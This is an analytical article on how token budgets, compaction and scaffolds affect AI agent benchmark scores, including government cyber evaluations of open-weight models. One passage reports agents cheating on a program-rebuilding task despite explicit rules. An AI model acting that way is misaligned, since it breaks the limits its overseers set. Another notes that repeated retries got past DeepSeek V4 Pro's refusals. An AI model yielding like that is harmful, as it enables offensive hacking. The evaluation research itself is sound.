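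The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* converts the trends to doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the higher budget and 67 to 91 days at the lower one. It compares these with AISI's earlier estimate of 4.7 months (about 143 days), but the budget explains only part of the difference. The earlier estimate also used the lower budget of 2.5 million tokens, and it covered models from late 2024 to February 2026, before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the trend. At the midpoint of each range, the doubling time fell by a factor of about 1.8 when AISI changed the period and the models, and by a similar factor again when it raised the token budget.

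## One long run or many short ones: AISI's study of seven benchmarks

Larger budgets raised scores on the cyber tasks, where an agent can test its own work. McFadyen and colleagues also looked at software, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, and asked whether agents achieve more with a given number of tokens in one long run or in several short ones.

AISI took the curves for the two cyber benchmarks from tests it had already run. For the main experiment, it ran six models on five other benchmarks: Terminal-Bench, SWE-Bench Pro, HealthBench, 12 public problems from FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). It left out the exam's multiple-choice questions because an agent with unlimited answers could simply guess. The models were three generations each of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT series, from Opus 4 and GPT-5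 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each model attempted every task ten times, five with feedback on whether each answer was right and five without, for a total of nearly 24,000 runs. Every run used the same simple scaffold, with compaction at 130,000 tokens and a limit of 999 answers.

Neither the main experiment nor the cyber data includes an open-weight model. How well the findings apply to one therefore depends on how closely it resembles the models tested.

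### Gains beyond the usual budget

McFadyen and colleagues needed to know the usual token budgets before they could measure the effect of larger ones. Of the 61 published sources they checked, 42 gave no token limit and 28 did not state how many answers a run allowed. For Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, they estimated how many tokens their own agents had used by the time a published limit on hours or turns would have stopped them. The gains are averages over the six models, and the last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

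| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap in the study | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

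McFadyen and colleagues conclude that both software benchmarks have little room for improvement beyond the usual budgets. That is reasonable for SWE-Bench Pro, where nearly doubling the budget made almost no difference. The evidence is weaker for Terminal-Bench, where the cap was only 37% above the usual budget and scores rose at close to the rate seen on FrontierMath. The usual budget is also a high estimate, because it assumes the 3.3 hours allowed for the longest tasks, while the median task gets 15 minutes. Most published runs on Terminal-Bench probably stop long before 7.3 million tokens.

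The FrontierMath figure is the least certain. With 12 problems, each is worth more than eight percentage points, and the gain varied between models by about as much as the average gain. The newer models may also have seen some of these public problems in training.

In its summary of the work, AISI reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. This is compatible with the table, which starts at 7.3 or 16 million tokens, when the agents had already made most of that gain. The 25% also appears to be relative. AISI gives a gain of about 22% for Humanity's Last Exam between 1 and 5 million tokens, which cannot mean percentage points because the whole rise from 64,000 to 5 million tokens was 12 points. Both software benchmarks ended near 67%, so a relative gain of 25% would be about 13 points.

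The HealthBench result is as useful as the FrontierMath one to someone running an open-weight model. If the model's advice on a medical question is poor after 16,000 tokens, another 10 million tokens are unlikely to improve it, at least in a scaffold this simple.

### Answering more than once

On SWE-Bench Pro, the agent could answer more than once, and success rose by 14.4 points between its first answer and its last. Adding 14 million tokens to the budget raised success by only 0.3 points. The first table doesn't show the 14.4-point gain because the score at the usual budget already includes every answer the agent had given by then. A published score from a test that allows only one answer could therefore be well below the study's score at the same number of tokens. The difference may be smaller than 14 points, since a model that knows it has only one answer may check it more carefully.

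| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Answers needed for 90% of the gain (without / with) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 / 3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 / 5 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 / 3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 / 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 / 13 |

Feedback made a statistically clear difference to eventual success only on SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the agent had no tools and could not check its answers, so when it learned that an answer was wrong, it could rule that answer out and knew to keep looking. On Terminal-Bench, where an agent can test much of its work by running it, feedback mainly reduced the number of answers the agent needed.

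The gains without feedback are measured as if the user could tell which of the agent's answers was right. On SWE-Bench Pro, taking the last answer was enough, because models that found a correct fix kept it. On HealthBench, models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

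How much feedback a user gets depends on the task. A proof checker or a successful break-in gives a clear signal. Someone fixing a newly reported bug can run the project's existing tests, but the test that would confirm the fix often doesn't exist yet. A user with an expert question that nobody available can answer gets no feedback, so they can't get the 25-point gain seen on Humanity's Last Exam.

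When a task has a success signal, building a scaffold that uses it takes little work. The scaffold only has to pass the result back to the model and ask it to refine its answer or try something different, which is all McFadyen and colleagues did. An evaluator who accepts a single answer on such a task is therefore testing a weaker agent than a user of an open-weight model would probably run.

### Ten short runs against one long one

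McFadyen and colleagues then compared ways of dividing a fixed number of tokens among runs. They cut their existing runs off at one half, one fifth or one tenth of the total budget and calculated the chance that at least one of 2, 5 or 10 such runs, respectively, had found a correct answer by then. On Terminal-Bench, for example, they compared one run of 10 million tokens with ten runs of 1 million.

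| Benchmark | Total budget | One run | Ten runs of a tenth | Ten runs overtake one at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 0.501 | 0.784 | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 0.417 | 0.606 | 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 10 million | 0.657 | 0.720 | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 0.625 | 0.653 | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 0.673 | 0.701 | 23–30 million |

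(HealthBench gives partial credit, so for this comparison a run counted as a success if its best answer scored above 0.38, the median.)

The curves cross because a run that is too short to finish has no chance of success, however often it is repeated. Suppose a task takes 1.5 million tokens, and runs that long succeed 60% of the time. With 10 million tokens in total, one run has a 60% chance of success. Ten runs of 1 million tokens have no chance, but five runs of 2 million have a 99% chance of at least one success. Once the total reaches 15 million, each of ten runs is also long enough to finish. A question from Humanity's Last Exam needs few tokens per try, so splitting beats a single run at a small total budget. A software repair needs millions, so ten runs overtake one only near the study's cap.

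Two features of the calculation favour the short runs. The first is that both approaches had the same token budget but didn't use the same number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, 98% of the runs without feedback ended because the agent kept repeating an answer, and only 2% used all their tokens. A single long run therefore often left much of its budget unused, while ten short runs used more of the same total. This is an advantage of restarting, but a scaffold could get some of it by starting a fresh run whenever the current one gets stuck.

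The other is that each short run could still give many answers, and half of the runs had feedback. The 0.606 on Humanity's Last Exam is the chance that at least one of roughly a hundred answers was correct, and a user would still need a way to recognise it. Wrongly accepted answers are unlikely to explain the gain, because the model that graded the exam accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers in a check against two stronger graders.

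The 0.028 gain on FrontierMath amounts to two successes out of 72 model-problem pairs. Even on Terminal-Bench, the gain was only six points, so for long technical tasks the study provides stronger evidence that each run must be long enough than that splitting the budget works better. The study left the cyber benchmarks out of this comparison.

### Why newer models gain less from splitting

On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from replacing one long run with ten short ones. The rank correlation between release date and this gain ranged from −0.33 on SWE-Bench Pro to −0.73 on Terminal-Bench. With only six models, a correlation at least as strong as −0.73 in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so the evidence on any one benchmark is weak. Three newer models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did worse with ten short runs than with one long one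 on FrontierMath, and Opus 4.6 also did worse on Terminal-Bench.

Greater reliability is part of the explanation. If an agent solves a task in half of its runs, ten runs raise its chance of solving it at least once from 50% to 99.9%. If it succeeds in 95% of its runs, more runs can add at most five percentage points. McFadyen and colleagues estimated the success rate on the tasks that each model had solved in at least two runs. Between the oldest and the newest model, the estimated rate rose by about 15 points on Terminal-Bench and about 60 on FrontierMath.

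Newer models can also solve tasks that older ones could not, and these tend to be harder. The share of Terminal-Bench tasks that a model solved at least twice rose by about 25 percentage points from the oldest model to the newest. If the additional tasks need long runs, splitting the budget into ten short runs removes the successes that distinguish newer models from older ones.

Older open-weight models fit this pattern, since DeepSeek-V3 and the Qwen model in the Princeton study both made poor use of long runs. A recent open-weight model may behave more like the newer closed models, but an evaluator would have to test it with both one long run and many short ones to find out. Users also don't have to split the token budget the same way for every task. They can start with several short runs, stop the ones that aren't making progress and give the most promising one millions more tokens. McFadyen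 and colleagues did not test such mixed strategies and regard their results as a conservative lower bound.

### What compaction keeps and loses

The number of steps in a run of 10 million tokens depends on how the scaffold manages the record. In the earlier example of an agent that adds 2,000 tokens to the record at each step, a budget of 100 million tokens lasts for about 316 steps without compaction, and by then the record is more than 630,000 tokens long. If the scaffold shrinks the record to 13,000 tokens whenever it reaches 130,000, the same budget lasts for more than 1,300 steps. Compaction can therefore quadruple the number of actions that a token budget allows, even when the model's context window is large enough to hold the whole record.

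A shorter record can also improve the model's accuracy. *Slipstream* (2026) cites reports that accuracy falls by 13.9% to 85% as the context grows, even when all the relevant information is still in it. Many agent systems therefore summarise the record well before the context window is full.

The agent loses whatever the summary leaves out. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this loss in *CompAct-Bench*, using 200 tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three. They stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, had one of twelve models compress the record to about a tenth of its length, and let the original agent continue from the summary. On average, the agent finished 56.7% of the tasks. With Claude Opus 5's summaries, which were the best, it finished 68.5%.

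The effect of compressing the record early or late depends heavily on where the agent keeps its progress. In web research, the findings exist only in the record, and success fell from 52.9% with early compression to 34.6% with late compression. In software repair, success rose from 64.0% to 86.1%, because by the later point the agent had saved most of its work in the project's files. An agent that took over those files three quarters of the way through, with no summary, still succeeded 71.9% of the time. After a bad summary, agents either repeated finished work until they ran out of steps, or treated a tentative finding as settled and stopped too early. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes a related problem in which an agent, after compaction, cannot tell a plan it wrote from a fact it had established.

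The test was harsh because the continuing agent received only as many steps as the original run had needed from that point, which left no spare steps for recovering lost information. The average software run was also only 8,800 tokens long, so the summary had to fit into fewer than 900. Compaction may do much less damage in longer runs with steps to spare.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found roughly this on three benchmarks in which agents reproduce research papers, rebuild programs or train small models. The study varied when the scaffold summarised the record, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The setting made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have context windows of about a million tokens, although GPT-5.4 went through many more compactions at the lower setting. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with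 a smaller window, scored 0.38 on the research papers when the scaffold summarised at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it summarised at 260,000 or later. The experiment covered only a few tasks per benchmark and ran each setting twice, so it could have missed small effects.

Salle and colleagues also tried four alternatives to having the model summarise its own work, and none was better. Having a smaller model write the summaries lowered GPT-5.4's score on the research papers from 0.59 to 0.43 but left Opus 4.6's about the same. A method that works for one model can therefore hurt another, so an open-weight model's score in a scaffold tuned for a different model may reflect the mismatch between them.

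The summaries were worst at preserving rules. The program-rebuilding task has three rules against cheating, one of which forbids using the internet. On average, the first summary in a run left out about one of the three and the tenth left out about two, although the scaffold's instructions were to keep any constraints. Salle and colleagues found that cheating began before the first summary, so the missing rules did not start it. But in very long runs, an evaluator can't assume the rules are still in the agent's context, and has to block forbidden shortcuts by technical means.

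Users who write their own scaffold can avoid much of this loss by repeating the original instructions after every compaction and having the agent save its findings to files as it works. Open-weight models can also write good summaries. In *CompAct-Bench*, the success rate was 62.0% with summaries by the open-weight Kimi K3 and 59.5% with summaries by the closed GPT-5.6 Sol. Two other open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, reached 57.8% and 52.0%. But the open-weight models wrote only the summaries, and closed models did the work that followed. Users who have a model's weights can also train it to write summaries and continue from them, as *CompactionRL* (2026) proposes.

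### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The largest effect of context handling so far comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gave two scores for the same model on two scaffolds, 62.7% and 99.9%. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between calls and compact long conversations.

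| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The Provider Adapter scored higher without a larger budget. It was cheaper at every level of effort, and it used 49% fewer tokens across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved. An agent that loses its reasoning after each call presumably has to spend tokens working out the same things again. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. A capability curve from the Standard harness alone would have suggested that the model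 needed more reasoning, when it lacked access to its earlier reasoning.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers on equal terms, and Astra's 62.7% is the right figure for that comparison. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. However, 99.9% is the better estimate of what a capable user could get out of Astra, and an evaluator who had tested it only with the Standard harness would have missed more than a third of what it could do.

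A developer of a closed model can hide its reasoning and decide whether to preserve it between calls. Users of an open-weight model can see all its output and keep as much as fits in the context window, so they can build an equivalent of the Provider Adapter. It is unclear how much they would gain, because ARC Prize changed the preservation of reasoning and the compaction at the same time, and OpenAI designed both for its own models. In the experiments by Salle and colleagues, deleting earlier reasoning before each summary lowered GPT-5.4's score on the research papers from 0.59 to 0.43, but did not hurt Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.3-Codex. An evaluator would have to test an open-weight model with and without its earlier reasoning to find out whether deleting it lowers the score.

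## DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3: government tests under different budgets

Nearly all the evidence on large budgets so far comes from closed models. In 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek's V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Both institutes express some of their results as a lag, the number of months since the release of a closed model that performs about as well.

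In April, CAISI (2026) found that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. Three more assessments followed in July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered the strongest open-weight model of the time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compared V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 with closed models on hacking tasks and reported that the two open-weight models lagged by 4 to 7 months. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out shortly before Moonshot released the model's weights.

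| Evaluator | Suite | Budget per attempt | Attempts | Scaffold | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | CTF-Archive-Diamond (285 hacking challenges) | 1 million weighted tokens | Not stated | Inspect's basic agent | Challenges solved | V4 Pro 32%, GLM-5.2 39% |
| CAISI | PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 1 million weighted tokens | Not stated | Inspect's basic agent | Hidden tests passed | V4 Pro 44%, GLM-5.2 42% |
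| CAISI | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 500,000 weighted tokens | Not stated | Inspect's basic agent | Score on the projects' tests | V4 Pro 74%, GLM-5.2 75% |
| CAISI | ExploitBench (41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine) | 300 messages | Not stated | Adapted basic agent | Partial credit | GLM-5.2 21% |
| AISI | 70 narrow hacking tasks | 2.5 million tokens | 5 | Simple agent | Average success | V4 Pro like Claude Opus 4.5, GLM-5.2 like Opus 4.6 |
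| AISI | The Last Ones (simulated network attack) | 100 million tokens | 10 | Basic agent with compaction | Average steps out of 32 | V4 Pro below Claude Sonnet 4.5, GLM-5.2 about 11 |
| UK AISI and CAISI | The Last Ones | 100 million tokens | 10 | Not stated | Average steps out of 32 | Kimi K3 17 |
| UK AISI and CAISI | ExploitBench | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Partial credit | Kimi K3 32%, GLM-5.2 24% |

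For its two rows, AISI used the same scaffold as in its earlier tests on the same suites. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's 32% score on the hacking challenges from a subset of them.

GLM-5.2 has two scores on ExploitBench, 21% and 24%, from reports published about two weeks apart. The difference could come from a different message limit, a change to the scaffold or the selection of runs. It is about a third of Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark, so when two models' scores come from different reports, a small lead may be weak evidence that one model is better.

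### What a weighted token counts

CAISI's budget of 1 million looks smaller than AISI's 2.5 million, but for a typical agent it is much larger. CAISI counts output tokens in full and input tokens at a discount:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Unique input counts each piece of text once, and total input counts it every time the model reads it. A token the model reads a hundred times adds 0.23 + 2 = 2.23 to CAISI's count. The same token adds 100 to the count on AISI's cyber suites, where McFadyen and colleagues describe the cap as covering all input, output and reasoning tokens.

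The agent in the earlier example adds 2,000 tokens to its record at each step. If it writes half of them and its tools return the other half, then after n steps it has written 1,000n tokens, received 1,000n tokens of new input and read about 1,000n² tokens in total. Its weighted count is 1,230n + 20n², which reaches 1 million after about 195 steps, when the model has processed some 38 million tokens. If AISI's limit of 2.5 million uses the all-inclusive count, it would stop the same agent after about 50 steps.

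Compaction changes these figures but doesn't reverse the comparison. If the scaffold shrinks the record from 130,000 to 13,000 tokens each time it fills up, 1 million weighted tokens are enough for the agent to take roughly 380 steps and process 27 million tokens. The 100 million tokens that AISI allows on The Last Ones would be about 3.7 million weighted tokens. For this agent, AISI's largest budget is therefore about four times CAISI's, although the two numbers differ by a factor of 100.

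Long reasoning also reduces the number of steps an agent gets much more under CAISI's weighted budget than under AISI's plain one. If the model writes another 8,000 tokens of reasoning at every step, which the scaffold then discards, the agent gets 91 steps instead of 195 under CAISI's limit and about 46 instead of 50 under AISI's. A model that reasons at length can therefore rank lower under a weighted budget than under a plain one. CAISI ran the open-weight models at their maximum reasoning setting.

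Weighting is useful in practice because providers charge less for input than for output, and much less for text the model has recently read. But the right weights depend on the model. At CAISI's listed prices, rereading costs 1.7% as much as output for GPT-5.4 mini and 0.4% for V4 Pro, so a weight of 2% counts rereading at about five times its actual relative price for V4 Pro. Evaluators can mostly avoid this problem by publishing the three raw counts next to the weighted total, so that others can convert the budget.

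CAISI notes that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', and gives its token budget, system prompt and scaffold as likely reasons. Its token budget for this benchmark was half of what it allowed on the other two agent benchmarks. V4 Pro's 74% is therefore not directly comparable to a score that a developer obtained with its own scaffold and limits.

### Inside The Last Ones

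The longest task in these assessments is The Last Ones, the simulated network attack that no model had finished on fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI built a corporate network for it, with about 20 machines in four subnets. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

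According to TechInformed, a technology news site, the steps follow a largely fixed order, and the later ones need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. An agent that has completed 16 steps has therefore done less than half the work, and going from 11 steps to 17 probably takes more work than going from 1 to 7.

The network is also easier to attack than most real ones. It has no defenders, setting off alerts carries no penalty, and AISI deliberately included a route to the goal. AISI therefore treats a completed run as evidence that a model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them.

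Each run can use up to 100 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that closed models kept making progress as the budget grew towards that limit, and AISI expected further gains beyond it. The curves are less certain above 10 million tokens because AISI had fewer long runs for several models. For Claude Opus 4.5, it had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and only 5 up to 100 million. If those 5 happened to be better than average, the curve would rise at 10 million even if the model gained nothing from more tokens.

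McFadyen and colleagues found that three of five closed models were still improving at 100 million tokens, the end of the range, although their criterion required only one extra step in one of five runs since the 50-million mark. The other two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model, had stopped early in the attack, while the newer of two versions of Claude Mythos Preview was already completing most of it.

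### Average steps, completed runs and best attempts

AISI reports the results of ten runs in several ways, which can rank models differently. One agent could average 16 steps by stopping at step 16 in every run, and another by finishing five runs and completing no steps in the other five. An attacker who can retry would much prefer the second agent.

The averages and completion counts together give the average length of the unfinished runs:

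| Model | Completed runs | Average steps, all runs | Average steps, unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 | 17.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 | 15.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | 16 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0 of 10 | about 11 | about 11 |

Mythos Preview's three completed runs account for 96 of the 220 steps across all ten of its runs. The other seven got only slightly further than a typical Opus 4.6 run, so much of the gap between the two models' averages comes from a few runs that got past the hard middle section and then finished.

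A chart of best attempts would put Kimi K3 level with Mythos Preview, at 32 steps each. The best attempt shows whether a model can complete the attack, but it also improves with more runs. If Kimi K3 completes the attack in one run out of ten on average, a five-run test would include no completions 59% of the time. Evaluators should therefore compare best attempts only for equal numbers of runs. GLM-5.2 had no completions in ten runs, which is still consistent with a success rate of up to about 26%.

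Completion counts from only ten runs are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is 0.3% to 45% for one success in ten runs and 7% to 65% for three. AISI later tested the newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed 6 of 10 runs. On these counts alone, the improvement from 3 to 6 could be due to chance, though the newer version also completed a second simulated network that no model had finished before.

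### GLM-5.2 stalls and Kimi K3 finishes once

GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of the attack with slightly fewer tokens than any other model that AISI tested, and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11. Then it stalled, while Opus 4.6 went on to average 16 steps. Over the whole budget, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier.

AISI notes that the curve alone does not show why GLM-5.2 stalled. The model may lack the security knowledge for a particular step, or it may lose track during a long run. An evaluator could tell these apart by starting some runs just after step 11 and giving the agent everything it would have found by then. If the agent moved on quickly, the obstacle would be that one step. If it soon stalled again, either the later steps are also beyond it or it handles long attacks badly. A shorter test of the same steps would help to tell which.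 The scaffold is also worth testing, because Salle and colleagues found that one model's score rose by more than half when the scaffold summarised the record later.

Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports a similar limit on Irregular's own tasks. The model solved none of the multi-stage attacks in one suite, although it often managed the reconnaissance or an early break-in. Its difficulty with long attacks is therefore probably not specific to The Last Ones. Irregular still places GLM-5.2's overall hacking ability in a similar range to that of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

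Kimi K3, released a month after GLM-5.2, reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the best of them completed 6 or 7 runs in 10. UK AISI and CAISI therefore describe Kimi K3 as significantly below the frontier.

That describes the ranking fairly, but the single completion matters more for judging whether an open-weight model can carry out such an attack at all. A test capped at 10 million tokens would very likely have missed that completion.

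The unfinished runs are harder to interpret because UK AISI and CAISI report Kimi K3's average at the limit without saying how many of the nine runs were still progressing when their tokens ran out. If many were, step 17 understates what the model would do with 200 million tokens. If most had been stuck for a long time, extra tokens would add little. If the target can be reset, a user could also start again. At a success rate of 10%, a user would need 22 runs for a 90% chance of at least one completion, using up to 2.2 billion tokens.

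ExploitBench shows the same contrast between partial progress and complete success. The agent gets a flawed version of Chrome's JavaScript engine and earns credit for each stage of an attack on it. Kimi K3 earned 32% of the available credit but did not reach the final and most serious stage, running code of its choice, on any of the 41 tasks. The leading models reached that stage on an average of 20 tasks.

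### Raising the budget without changing the lag

A larger budget can make every model more capable and leave the lag as it was. CAISI's method for combining benchmarks makes this easy to see. It borrows item response theory from school testing, where examiners estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions from the same table of right and wrong answers. On CAISI's scale, in which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten,

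chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400))

CAISI estimated V4 Pro's ability at 800 points, Opus 4.6's at 999 and GPT-5.5's at 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

If a larger budget tripled every model's odds of success on every task, V4 Pro's success rate on that task would rise from 50% to 75%, and Opus 4.6's from 76% to 90%. In the formula, this is equivalent to making every task easier by the same amount, so the 199-point gap between the two models and the lag would not change, even though V4 Pro would fail half as often. If the extra tokens helped only the closed models, the gap would widen.

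AISI first compared V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 with closed models on 70 narrow tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It then repeated the comparison on its full suite of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens, and the same closed models were the closest matches. This suggests that the two open-weight models gained about as much from the larger budget as Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did. AISI had found that all the closed models it tested gained from such an increase, so the open-weight models very probably improved in absolute terms too.

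The check is coarse. AISI changed the budget and the tasks together, so their effects could have cancelled out. Matching each result to the nearest model also hides small shifts, because leading closed models appear only every month or two. Of the 70 tasks in the original comparison, 43 are at the two easiest of AISI's four levels and only 8 are at expert level. Easy tasks usually need few tokens, so many would give the same result under either cap.

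On the longest task, The Last Ones, the budget did affect the lag. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 made the same progress up to step 11. If AISI had stopped its runs there, it would have matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 and reported a lag of about four months. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 moved ahead, so GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5 instead, a lag of nearly seven months. AISI considers its network attacks weaker evidence than its narrow tasks because it has only a few of them, but says the other attacks gave broadly similar results.

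V4 Pro shows an even larger difference between short and long tasks. On the narrow tasks it matched Opus 4.5, then five months old. On The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and was not among the best closed models for hacking even at release. Any single estimate of how far open-weight models lag therefore depends on task length, and a low token cap removes part of that dependence by cutting off the long tasks.

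Defenders can learn a good deal from the lag measured at any shared budget about how long they have before open-weight models catch up with today's closed ones. But to judge what someone can do with a model that is already available for download, they need its absolute performance, which tests at 2.5 million tokens underestimate.

### Eight months or five

CAISI put V4 Pro eight months behind, and AISI put it five months behind. The institutes measured different things, so their budgets don't necessarily explain the difference. CAISI gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, while AISI's estimate covers only hacking.

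CAISI found GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI's estimate of the lag therefore differed by two months depending on the mix of subjects. AISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on its narrow hacking tasks, although the two institutes used different tasks and token counts. This agreement would be surprising if budgets were the main reason for disagreement between the institutes.

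A shortage of tokens is also unlikely to explain V4 Pro's weaker result at CAISI. CAISI's limit on hacking tasks allowed the example agent about four times as many steps as AISI's did. Some of V4 Pro's largest deficits were in areas where a token cap matters little. It scored 46% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, compared with 63% for Opus 4.6. It did at least as well as Opus 4.6 on the three mathematics tests.

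Part of the disagreement may come from rounding to the nearest model. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Jack Clark interprets AISI's chart as placing V4 Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. GPT-5, which CAISI named as V4 Pro's closest match, came out in August 2025, eight months before V4 Pro. On Clark's reading, AISI's estimate for the narrow tasks would be five to eight months, with CAISI's figure at the upper end.

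The choice of benchmarks can matter more than any of these factors. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its technical report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI had committed to its suite before it saw the results. Some of its tests are not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train for them, deliberately or by accident.

The same caution applies to Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai had trained the model specifically on hacking tasks and was giving access only to selected security partners. CyberGym also does not test long attacks, so GLM-5.3 could score high on it and still share GLM-5.2's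 weakness in them.

The lag seems to have shrunk since 2025, when AISI's internal tests put open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind on hacking. CAISI's results from that period are consistent with that gap. In its evaluation, Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from November 2025, solved 40% of Cybench, compared with 47% for Claude Opus 4, which was almost six months older, and 74% for GPT-5. GLM-5.2 caught up with models from before the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, but AISI warns that its latest figures do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump.

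### What the evaluators left untried

AISI says that its set-up probably underestimates the open-weight models slightly, because it made no specific effort to adapt the scaffold or settings to them. It gives no measurement of this effect, which could be larger, judging by how much older open-weight models gained from revising their own scaffold in the experiments by Fan and colleagues. Newer models may have less to gain, and closed models would also improve with better scaffolds, so the lag behind closed models might again change less than the open-weight models' measured performance.

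For the mathematics tests, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 Z.ai's instruction on how to lay out its answer. Without it, the scores were 5 to 10% lower. CAISI also ran V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own servers with the developers' recommended settings, and reproduced some of the developers' published scores to rule out errors in its installation. These checks make it less likely that a faulty set-up lowered the models' scores, but they do not show how well the basic agent suits the models on long hacking tasks.

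Kimi K3's assessment was more limited. Because of how the model was hosted, UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their hacking tests, and based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. They also tested it before its weights were public, so the result doesn't reflect anything users have since learned about running or modifying it.

Refusals seem to have had little effect on the scores. GLM-5.2 never refused on the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI used to check for refusals, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. V4 Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, mostly those involving reverse engineering, but a few repeated attempts were enough to get past the refusals. An evaluator who ran each task only once would have recorded them as failures, even though a user could easily retry.

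The closed models in CAISI's capability tests and the Kimi K3 assessment ran without their developers' filters. This is the right way to compare the underlying technology. But the public versions have these filters, so the lag overstates how far a user of an open-weight model is behind someone misusing an ordinary closed-model account. On some hacking tasks, the open-weight model may be the most capable public model that will do the work.

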